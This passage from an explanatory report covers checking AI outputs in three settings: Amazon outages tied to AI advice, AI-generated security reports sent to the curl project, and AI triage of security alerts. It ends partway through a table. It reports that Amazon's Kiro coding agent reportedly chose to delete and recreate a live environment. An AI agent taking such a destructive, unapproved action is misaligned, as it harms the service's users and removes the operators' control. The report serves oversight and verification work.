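| The wiki incident, date unknown | Unknown | Wrong advice from an AI tool | Unknown |

If only one incident involved an AI tool and Q contributed to the March 2 incident, the wiki advice was probably part of that incident rather than the six-hour outage. Amazon has not confirmed this.

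The remaining claims conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial covers one week of incidents, while the deleted reference covered a pattern going back to 2025. The two sides may also mean different things by a new approval rule. According to NDTV, Dave Treadwell, who runs Amazon's e-commerce systems, announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change, pass automated reliability checks and have two people review their work. As reported, these rules applied to changes to those systems whether or not AI had helped, so Amazon could introduce them and still deny making a rule about AI.

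Amazon denied that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats additional senior review as established fact, but the evidence for it is a press report that Amazon disputes.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In February 2026 Amazon had contested another Financial Times report, about its AI coding agent Kiro. In December 2025, Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which disrupted Cost Explorer for 13 hours. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, use Cost Explorer to track their spending. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called this and an earlier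 outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon said the disruption was brief and that no customers had enquired about it. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, it affected one service in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". However, Gizmodo describes the earlier incident as not reaching any customer-facing AWS service, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

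Amazon blamed user error. Kiro requests authorization by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. According to Gizmodo, two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but here the agent had the engineer's permissions and could make the change without that approval. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

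Amazon said the engineer's permissions were too broad. That may be true, but Kiro may also have made an error, since the newspaper reported that it chose a destructive fix. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion regardless of who was to blame.

Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by AI agents.

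### Why advice needs a different check from code

A reviewer can test a code change on a private copy of the system before it goes live. Advice such as "You can safely restart this service" gives the reviewer nothing to run, so it is first tested when someone restarts the live service. The reviewer should therefore ask for the exact command, since some tools can preview a command's effects without running it.

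Advice is also harder to trace, because when an engineer reads a recommendation and types the command, the system records only what the engineer did. A rule that requires approval for AI-assisted changes then depends on the engineer mentioning the advice. The 90-day reset avoided this problem by covering critical systems regardless of where the idea for a change came from.

### Five questions about one recommendation

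Amazon has not published the advice its engineer followed, so this example is invented. Suppose an online shop's product pages are slow. An AI tool advises the engineer on duty to clear the price cache on all 40 web servers and adds that the cache will refill within a minute. The cache is a copy of the prices that each server keeps to avoid querying the main database every time.

**What is the source of the advice?** The engineer asks the tool for its source and opens the wiki page. The page explains how to clear the cache on one server after a pricing mistake. According to the page, the cache refills within a minute. It doesn't mention slow pages or clearing every server's cache at once, so the tool must have inferred that part. If the tool can't name a source, the engineer should treat the advice as a guess.

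**How old is the source?** The last edit to the page was four years ago. An old page can still be right, and a recent edit may only have corrected the spelling, so the engineer checks what has changed since then. The shop had 100,000 products then and has two million now. If the refill time has grown in proportion, it is now 20 minutes.

**Does the advice apply to this system?** When the page was written, prices had their own database. The colleague who runs it says checkout now uses it too, so overloading it would stop sales as well as slow the product pages.

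**Can the engineer try it on a small part first?** The 40 servers receive 20,000 price requests a second. They answer 19,000 from their caches and pass 1,000 to the database, which can handle 5,000. Clearing one cache would add at most 475 requests a second, but clearing all 40 would send the database 20,000, four times its limit. The engineer should start with one server and see whether its pages get faster. If they don't, the advice was wrong but has done little harm. If they do, the engineer can't clear the other 39 together, because the database can handle at most eight empty caches at a time.

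**How can the engineer undo it?** The engineer can't undo clearing a cache, which takes 20 minutes to refill. The engineer can save a copy first, or take the server out of use so that the other 39 serve customers. It also helps to decide beforehand what level of database load should stop the work.

Opening the wiki page takes a minute or two and is enough to show that the advice goes beyond its source. Answering the other questions depends more on people who know the system, which is the main reason to involve a senior engineer.

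### What senior approval adds

A senior engineer's approval is an independent check if they know something nobody has written down, for example, that checkout moved to the price database last year. It also gives the decision a clear owner. Wharton recommends senior review of AI-suggested changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customer experience.

The most obvious drawback is delay. Experienced engineers are few, and a queue for their approval can grow as quickly as the queue for code review did at the company that doubled its output. Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon's new peer review needs the people the company has been laying off. Amazon cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg, but the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. The figures don't show how many potential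 reviewers left.

An approver may also have too little information to judge a request. One that reads "clear price cache, low risk, refills in one minute" only repeats the AI tool's claims under an engineer's name. AWS guidance describes how developers can make an agent's workflow pause until a reviewer uses a separate application to approve or reject the next step. The pause ensures that someone decides, but how well they decide depends on what the application shows them. For the price cache, it should show the wiki page and its date, the exact command, the result on one server and the plan for undoing the change.

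Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), he compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms because most are false. Brandwine offers this analogy rather than measurements from Amazon, but the experiments on rare errors in the case on financial documents are consistent with his claim. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, which are worth less to customers if a person has to approve every step.

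Brandwine made this argument in June 2026, three months after Amazon reportedly required two reviewers for changes to its critical systems. His argument and that requirement are compatible if people review a few important changes and leave an agent's routine steps to other safeguards.

Under the rule the Financial Times reported, the engineer's rank would have determined which changes needed approval. That looks like a poor criterion, because senior people often have the access to do the most damage. The engineer in the Kiro incident reportedly had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees. Selecting changes by how much harm they could do, as in the reset's list of critical systems, makes better use of an approver's time.

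Approvers also need to be free to take that time. In October 2026, Amazon's senior engineers told colleagues in a memo that counts of code changes and reviews were "deeply flawed" measures of performance (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They added that these counts had so far correlated well with useful results. Even so, an approver whose manager counts completed reviews has a reason not to spend an hour on one.

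### Permissions and staged release

Amazon concluded that its systems had let one team's mistake in the wiki incident have a broader impact than it should have. Technical limits can reduce the damage a mistake could do, which engineers call its blast radius, even when nobody notices that the advice was wrong.

An AWS outage in 2017, before the company had AI agents, shows why such limits matter. An authorized employee following an established procedure meant to remove a few servers from S3, Amazon's online storage service, but mistyped part of the command and removed far more. Senior approval of the plan would not have helped, because the plan was correct. The failure disrupted many websites for about three hours. According to Lee (2026), in *5 lessons from Amazon’s S3 cloud blunder*, Amazon said it would fix the tool, which had allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly.

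Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do. An agent that maintains a service may need to read its records and restart it, but rarely needs to delete it. Brandwine says each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record what it did on a named employee's behalf. A separate identity also allows the agent to have fewer permissions than the employee. He reports that agents choose safer actions when their instructions explain why an action would cause an outage, instead of only forbidding it. Such explanations may make bad decisions rarer, but an agent can still ignore them, so they don't replace narrow permissions.

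Permissions can't stop an action that is allowed but unwise. The engineer on duty has to be able to clear caches, for example, and so can also clear them on bad advice. Staged release limits the damage by applying a change to one server, then a few, then the rest, with a pause at each stage to check for problems. It works less well when the damage appears slowly, as when a change corrupts data that nobody reads until the next day. It also can't help much with a setting that every server shares.

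Technical limits can fail too. Amazon described the Kiro incident as a failure of permissions, so someone has to review who and what has access to live systems. People can also bypass limits. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorization among the causes Treadwell identified, and the March 5 change reportedly skipped an existing process. It is safer for the software that releases changes to block any without the required approval.

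Amazon also updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident. Correcting one page does not fix other outdated pages, so each page needs an owner and the date someone last confirmed it. Records of past incidents can show which pages to confirm first, and the case on false citations in court explains how to keep them.

Limits and approval work best when they cover different requests. The shop could set its cache tool to let any engineer clear up to five servers at a time. A request to clear all 40 at once would go to a senior engineer, along with the result from the first server and the current load on the database.

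## The curl project's security reports: confirming claimed vulnerabilities

At the end of January 2026, the curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws were taking up too much of its maintainers' time. By April the share of correct reports had recovered, but there were twice as many reports, and checking them took more time than ever.

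curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a software library that other programs can build in to do the same. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. A presentation by Stenberg (2026) names seven people on its security team, including him.

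### How the team handles a report

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. Many other flaws are ordinary bugs, which make a program misbehave without helping an attacker. Much of the team's work is telling the two apart.

Under the curl disclosure policy, anyone who suspects a serious vulnerability reports it privately through HackerOne, a website for such reports. A team member acknowledges the report, and the team then investigates and either accepts it or explains why it was rejected. For each accepted vulnerability, the team fixes the code, writes a public description and assigns a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. The team also publishes every report it has handled, including incorrect ones, so curl has an unusually open record of how often such claims are correct.

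### From 15% to below 5% and back

From 2019 to January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for vulnerabilities they found. Stenberg estimated that "somewhere north of 15%" of reports in the earlier years were confirmed, but the counts he published at the time, some under the username bagder, give rates of 15% or slightly less. The periods in the first three rows overlap.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share confirmed |
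|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2022 | 129 | 17 | 13% |
| Start of the bounty to about January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 15% |
| Start of the bounty to April 2025 | 520 | 78 | 15% |
| 2025 | | | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | | | 15–16% |

The 2025 figure of "below 5%" is harder to check. Confirmed vulnerabilities totaled 87 when the bounty ended, nine more than in April 2025. For those nine to be less than 5% of reports, more than 180 reports must have arrived in those nine months, or more than 20 a month. Stenberg later wrote that the pace in May 2026, more than one report a day, was double that of 2025, which suggests about 15 a month in 2025 and a rate nearer 7%. The rate clearly fell by half or more, but "below 5%" may be a little too low for the whole year.

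Bad reports had become harder to recognise. On December 28, 2023, someone reported a buffer overflow, a bug that writes data outside the memory set aside for it. The report was neatly written and proposed a fix, so it took Stenberg much longer to dismiss than a clumsier one would have. Within 19 minutes he had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where it was. The answers contained more hallucinations, and he closed the report that afternoon.

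AI also found real flaws during the worst months. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, noted that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. A week later, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, reported that none of that week's twelve HackerOne submissions had been confirmed. Some good reports also came by email, so the HackerOne figures understate how many the team received.

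The project moved its reports to GitHub when it ended the bounty, found that GitHub lacked features it needed, and returned to HackerOne on March 1 without the rewards. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that false AI reports were no longer a problem, that the confirmation rate was back to 15–16%, and that almost every report now involved AI. The team confirmed one of seven reports in a single week that month, which is consistent with his figure (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*).

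Better tools are probably the main reason the quality of the reports improved. When asked what the project had done to improve it, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The project had stopped paying rewards a month earlier, which probably drove away some people who had been submitting guesses for money. But developers from 27 other open-source projects told him they saw the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards at the same time.

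The number of confirmed vulnerabilities then grew faster than Stenberg expected. In April he thought curl might publish nearly 50 in 2026, and in May he raised that to at least 60. He wrote in *A gold ceremony to remember* that the team had confirmed 81 by late in the year. By comparison, the bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years.

### Two scans by Anthropic's tools

Most reports come from strangers who use AI in ways the team can't see. Two scans of the whole codebase show more clearly what the AI itself gets wrong.

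The first used Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially gave to only a few organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the team a report on May 6. As Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity.

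The second scan came from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up. On November 5 it sent curl an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl".

| The team's verdict | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
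| Backwards | 0 | 1 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

Of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings, 11% were vulnerabilities, but 41 pointed to something that needed fixing. Most were real faults, unlike the hallucinated buffer overflow of 2023, but the scanner had overstated what an attacker could do with them.

Mythos's report stated that each finding had been "re-verified by direct source inspection", meaning that the AI had reread the code. Three of the five findings described limitations already disclosed to users in curl's documentation. Rereading the code was unlikely to correct that mistake, because the evidence was in the documentation.

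### The fix that would have caused the flaw

OSS-Scanner's backwards finding warned of a flaw that the code did not have, and the change it recommended would have created that flaw. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program stores a user's name in 16 bytes of memory:

```c
char name[16];
if(len >= 16)
  return ERROR;
```

In C, a piece of text needs one extra byte to mark its end, so 16 bytes can hold at most 15 characters. The check correctly rejects anything longer. An AI tool reports that the check could allow an overflow and recommends replacing `>=` with `>`. With that change, the program would accept a 16-character name and overflow the buffer by writing the end marker into a 17th byte, which belongs to something else.

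A reviewer can find this out by running both versions with names of 15, 16 and 17 characters. Both accept 15 and reject 17. With 16, the original returns an error and the "repaired" version writes outside its memory, which a memory-checking tool will report. As with the £500 discount, the project's existing tests could all pass if none checks the exact limit.

### Steps for confirming a vulnerability

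The reviewer should start by trying to reproduce the fault on the latest release. This may take minutes if the report includes a script that triggers the fault. Otherwise, someone on the team has to write one, and failing to reproduce the fault doesn't prove that the report is false.

The team next checks whether an attacker can reach the fault. In late 2025 a researcher reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for an address beginning with a dot, such as `https://.example.com/`. The fault was real, and the team fixed it. But the internet's naming system does not allow such addresses, so an attacker would normally need access to the victim's computer to make one work. Stenberg judged the risk too small for a CVE number. The researcher appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times before agreeing with the team in June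 2026.

The reviewer then compares the behaviour with the documentation. This step would have ruled out three of Mythos's five findings. The curl policy lists other behaviour the team does not normally treat as a vulnerability, including small memory leaks and transfers that never end. Any server can stall a transfer by sending nothing, so programs that use curl need to handle that anyway. It isn't always clear whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability, and the policy allows for argument about what the documentation means.

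If the claim passes these checks, the team rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical, based on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS-Scanner, reported that a malicious server could make curl keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and make curl run the attacker's code. But the victim had to be uploading a file of about 135 kilobytes to that server, and the computer's memory had to be arranged in a particular way. A crash was the most likely result. The team rated the flaw high instead of critical because an attack was possible but very difficult.

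A report can identify a real fault but propose the wrong fix, so the fix needs its own test. The script that triggers the fault should do so on the old code but not on the new code. The reviewer also runs the project's other tests and tries inputs close to the one in the report. Looking for the same mistake elsewhere in the code is worthwhile too. According to Stenberg, as soon as curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to search for anything it missed.

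### What a submitter should supply

Stenberg's guide for people reporting vulnerabilities asks for:

- a short opening paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem and the harm it could do
- a script or program that triggers the flaw
- the version tested, and the earliest version with the flaw
- a proposed fix, even an imperfect one

He also expects submitters to read the documentation first and to stay available for questions. The opening paragraph is convenient for the team and also tests the submitter, since someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably hasn't understood what the AI found.

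It would also make sense to ask submitters to state what an attacker has to control, such as the server, the user's settings or the computer itself, which would help establish whether an attacker could reach the flaw. Submitters could also run the triggering script on the repaired code and report the result. A submitter who tried to supply a working script for OSS-Scanner's backwards finding would have discovered that there was nothing to trigger.

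Good evidence makes confirmation much faster. Tong's report included a complete software environment in which the team could watch the attack happen, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. It brought its next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on October 14, 29 days after the report.

### When most reports are credible

A correct report takes more work than a false one, which wastes time only until the team closes it. After confirming a flaw, the team has to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, agree on a description with the researcher and publish it. Stenberg wrote in May 2026 that he spent almost all his days on this work and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his working hours.

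The confirmation rate does not show how much the work has increased. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* reported 18 submissions in 24 hours, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier, when the pace was about nine a month. At four times that pace and the same 15% confirmation rate, the team has five vulnerabilities a month to fix instead of one or two, and about 31 other reports to assess instead of eight. Many of those 31 describe real bugs, which also need fixing.

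In July 2026 the team stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to neglected work, and no emergency occurred. He said nobody could yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but he would be surprised if they had.

Since October 26, the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them and check the fixes. Flaws rated high or critical stay private until the fix is ready. Stenberg accepts the drawback that attackers can read about a publicly reported flaw before users have a repaired version. He expects each report to take as much work as before, shared among more people.

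The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. AI tools try unusual combinations of curl's many options, and some combinations produce faults that no real user is likely to meet. Accepting them all as vulnerabilities would create work for others too, because security staff around the world have to check and update their systems for each new CVE. But a team under this much pressure may reject a report that matters.

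### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs roughly seven in ten websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and affected every version since 2012. Calif's *php2shell* credits the discovery to the security research company Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz. The researchers used AI models in their audits.

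Mihail Kirov writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that his 2024 audit of PHP's core reported two problems in the same code and filed one of them as a crash. In 2026 three teams independently turned that defect into a working attack within six weeks. Kirov now works for Tolmo, which sells security tools, so his employer benefits from the message in the title. But the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, also admits to the delay. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the foundation knew of one of the flaws in 2024, but work on it stalled because the people involved could not agree on a fix.

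The release was then rushed, as details of the vulnerabilities leaked a day before the planned announcement, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attacks to October 17, three days before the leak, so attackers had not needed it. Website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether they had installed it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

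The extent of the damage is less clear. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the release, and the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes the attack as ravaging servers in early November. A month later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. Even if there were no mass break-ins, the delay forced thousands of organisations to do in a day what they could have done calmly in 2024.

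The delay had two causes. Nobody had shown in 2024 that the crash could become an attack, so it looked less urgent than it was. The disagreement over the fix then added to the delay. Faster reproduction would have addressed only the first cause. A project can deal with such disagreements by naming someone to decide when the others can't agree.

The first problem could affect curl too. Its policy normally excludes faults that let a malicious server crash the program "and nothing worse", but it can be very hard to tell whether something worse is possible. Tong's flaw would also have looked like only a crash to anyone who stopped investigating early. A sensible precaution is to keep a list of reports closed as "only a crash" and retest them whenever much better tools become available. Three teams needed only six weeks to find the attack in PHP.

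### The case for AI scanning and its limits

In the article where he called the excitement over Mythos "primarily marketing", Stenberg also argues that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any earlier kind of code analyser, and that projects which don't use them leave the flaws for attackers to find. AI tools other than Mythos had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg is sometimes quoted as a critic of AI because of the Mythos remark and his complaints about false reports.

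He gives several reasons for the improvement. AI tools can detect comments that don't match what the code does. They can compare the code with the published rules for an internet protocol, and examine versions for computers on which the project can't run its usual tools. They are also good at explaining what they find. Developers can use the same abilities to scan AI-generated code before it reaches a reviewer.

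The scans of curl also reveal little about how a tool would perform on other software. Few programs have had as much testing, and earlier AI tools had removed many of the easier bugs before the Mythos scan, so a short list of findings doesn't show that Mythos was weak or that curl was safe. The May report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but four months later Tong reported one serious enough to bring a release forward. If the faulty code was already there in May, the Mythos scan missed it.

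With so many reports to assess, maintainers may want AI to help check them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI models respond to wrong information when auditing code. They gave models C and C++ functions, some vulnerable and some repaired, along with notes from an analysis program, some of which were deliberately false. When a note claimed that a missing safety check was present, the models' detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note claimed that an existing check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

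An AI system that sorts security reports may therefore dismiss one too readily because of, for example, a comment in the code stating that an earlier function has already checked the length. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. When the notes were falsely reassuring, having a model check each one against the code in a separate step, and then showing it which were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. A maintainer who uses AI to reject reports should open the earlier function and confirm that the check is there.

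## Security alerts: checking an AI's advice to close a case

Like curl's maintainers, a company's security operations centre (SOC) has to decide which warnings to dismiss, but it does so thousands of times a day. Its analysts watch the company's computers and networks for signs of an attack. Monitoring software raises an alert when something, such as a large data transfer at night, matches a rule. A first-line analyst then closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a colleague for a fuller investigation. Escalating a harmless alert wastes the colleague's time, but closing a real one can leave an attacker in the network, because people rarely look at a closed alert again.

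### Why most alerts are harmless

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the security operations centre of an American supercomputing centre. Its nine staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of alerts were linked to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate reason. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

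In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) report a SOC manager's example of a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because a large encrypted transfer at night also looks like data theft. Someone has to know about the backups to tell the two apart.

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate screening tool will raise mostly false alarms. Many security operations centres (SOCs) can't keep up. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. Without an AI system, often nobody would look at those alerts at all.

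### How five AI methods missed attacks

An AI system investigates an alert by searching the organisation's logs, much as an analyst would. Suppose the alert concerns a successful login to an email account. The AI searches for other logins and finds seven in three minutes, all from the same office computer. These could come from a script using a stolen password or from a mail program reconnecting. The AI can then look for failed logins and logins from outside the office before it recommends closing or escalating the alert.

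Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH to test this work, and describe it in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded computer activity, including a staged attack, and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 from the attack. The AI saw one alert at a time and had to choose its own searches. All five methods used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and no human analysts took part. Some of the counts below are calculated from rates and totals in the paper.

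| Method | How it reaches a decision | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority decision | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70%) |

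The simplest method missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text and missed the most.

Many misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the AI searched for the wrong name or hour. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that retrieved no records. Failed searches are only part of the explanation, because in the other 391 the AI retrieved records and still closed the alert.

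Reviewing decisions afterwards made them worse overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. Both reviews took place in the same context as the investigation, so the model reread its own reasoning along with the evidence. In 74 of the 95 decisions changed under Self-Refine, the model had not retrieved any new records.

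### A separate reviewer and stronger evidence for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several AI agents. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge makes the decision or asks for more evidence. Escalating a case requires concrete evidence of an attack. Closing one requires evidence of a harmless explanation, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it, so a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

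AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while Direct-Prompt missed 40.4%. But AIDA raised 12 false alarms, compared with one for Direct-Prompt. The table applies these rates to 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 40 | 3 |
| Attacks escalated | 60 | 97 |
| False alarms | 10 | 116 |
| Alerts closed | 9,930 | 9,787 |

More than half of AIDA's escalations would then be false alarms, compared with 5% in the benchmark, where attacks were much more common. For most SOCs, catching 37 more attacks would easily justify about 100 extra false alarms. At the paper's prices, processing the 10,000 alerts would cost about $1,090 with AIDA and about $160 with Direct-Prompt.

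The judge's separate review cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but doesn't explain the fall in misses. The judge overturned the investigator 31 times, each time correctly closing an alert that the investigator had wanted to escalate, so AIDA would have missed the same seven attacks without it. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigator working alone caught as many attacks as the full system. Its instructions were to treat closing as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones found little. Those instructions probably account for most of the drop in the miss rate, though the study did not test them separately.

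A reviewer who sees only the investigator's evidence can also miss what the investigator missed. In a second test scenario, AIDA missed one attack because the investigator had searched for a web address that appeared only once. The challenger and the judge both accepted the incomplete evidence.

The main benchmark also covered a narrow range of attacks. All but five of its 225 alerts came from two kinds of scanning, in which an attacker probes a website for weaknesses. AIDA missed four of the other five. The 3.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often it would miss an intruder who is already inside.

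### Analysts who received wrong advice

ALERT-BENCH doesn't measure whether a person would correct the AI's mistakes. Bono (2025) tested this for Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, using the company's own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails. The trial gave 167 security analysts 25 emails each. Some saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group did not. Each set included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.

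| Planted mistake | Wrong decisions by analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong decisions by the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Analysts were almost three times as likely to miss a malicious email when the AI wrongly called it safe, even though Bono had told them how often each kind of verdict was right.

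Bono concludes that analysts should not review "not malicious" verdicts at all, because they mostly agree with the agent and could better spend the time elsewhere. Analysts did find several times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent sorted them. But when the agent wrongly judged malicious emails "not malicious", analysts who saw that verdict still caught 54% of them, and those who saw no verdict caught 83%. These results support hiding the verdict more than they support ending the review.

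Hiding the AI's verdict can also lead to errors. The control group, which did not see it, wrongly flagged 35% of harmless emails, compared with 14% for analysts who saw correct verdicts. A SOC could therefore use blind review for a sample of closed cases and have a third person examine the evidence when the reviewer and the AI disagree.

### What practitioners want and what they do

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. When asked to rate five risks of language models, almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating. One manager said that as people get used to good answers, "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" Others blamed time pressure, fatigue and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. A security chief said the problem had shifted from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

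Most wanted AI systems to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. Many also wanted reasons and sources that they could verify. Nearly all suggested connecting the model to the organisation's own records so it would know about things like the backups, but only one reported doing so. The interviews show what practitioners fear and prefer, but not how often over-reliance causes a miss.

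*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how six experienced analysts used an AI assistant in a university's security operations center. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report, and the analysts chose when to use it. Over 108 cases, they reused some or all of its text in 91%, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. The analysts often had context that the assistant lacked. For example, it gave uncertain verdicts on 15 alerts for one kind of network tunnel, which analysts closed because students commonly set up such tunnels.

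Analysts began using the assistant much more after it started attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The screenshots were better evidence than its summary because the language model wrote the summary but could not produce the screenshots. The model once invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst caught by asking where the address had come from.

Nearly all the analysts' changes made the verdict less serious, and the study's counts imply that they accepted all 38 of the AI's "benign" verdicts, so these figures don't prove that the analysts were vigilant. Those 38 verdicts may all have been right, but nobody independently rechecked the cases, and Bono's trial suggests that analysts are more likely to accept a wrong "benign" verdict than any other wrong verdict.

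### A higher bar for closing than for escalating

How sure an AI system should be before it closes an alert depends on how much work each kind of error would cause. Suppose a full investigation takes 20 minutes and a missed attack causes 200 hours of work, or 12,000 minutes. If the chance of an attack is p, closing the alert causes an average of 12,000 × p minutes of work, while escalating it takes 20. Closing saves time only if p is below 20/12,000, or one in 600. An AI system that is 95% sure an alert is harmless should therefore escalate it.

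Few AI systems can estimate such small chances accurately, so fixed rules should decide some cases first. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation of a large company's network. A language model that could close alerts freely removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale then sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when its confidence was at least 90%. Gemini 4 wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, which is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 11%. In a further set of simulations, it wrongly closed four attacks.

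The same standard should apply when a person closes an alert. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) used a model to estimate that having analysts review every alert, instead of about one in eight, would cut false alarms by about 95%. But it would also lower the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the model assumes that analysts miss one attack in ten.

A short evidence checklist can help analysts apply the standard for closing a case. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) presents a structured process for first-line investigations, and the failures in ALERT-BENCH suggest what such a list should include. The answers below are for an invented backup alert.

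| Question before closing | Answer |
|---|---|
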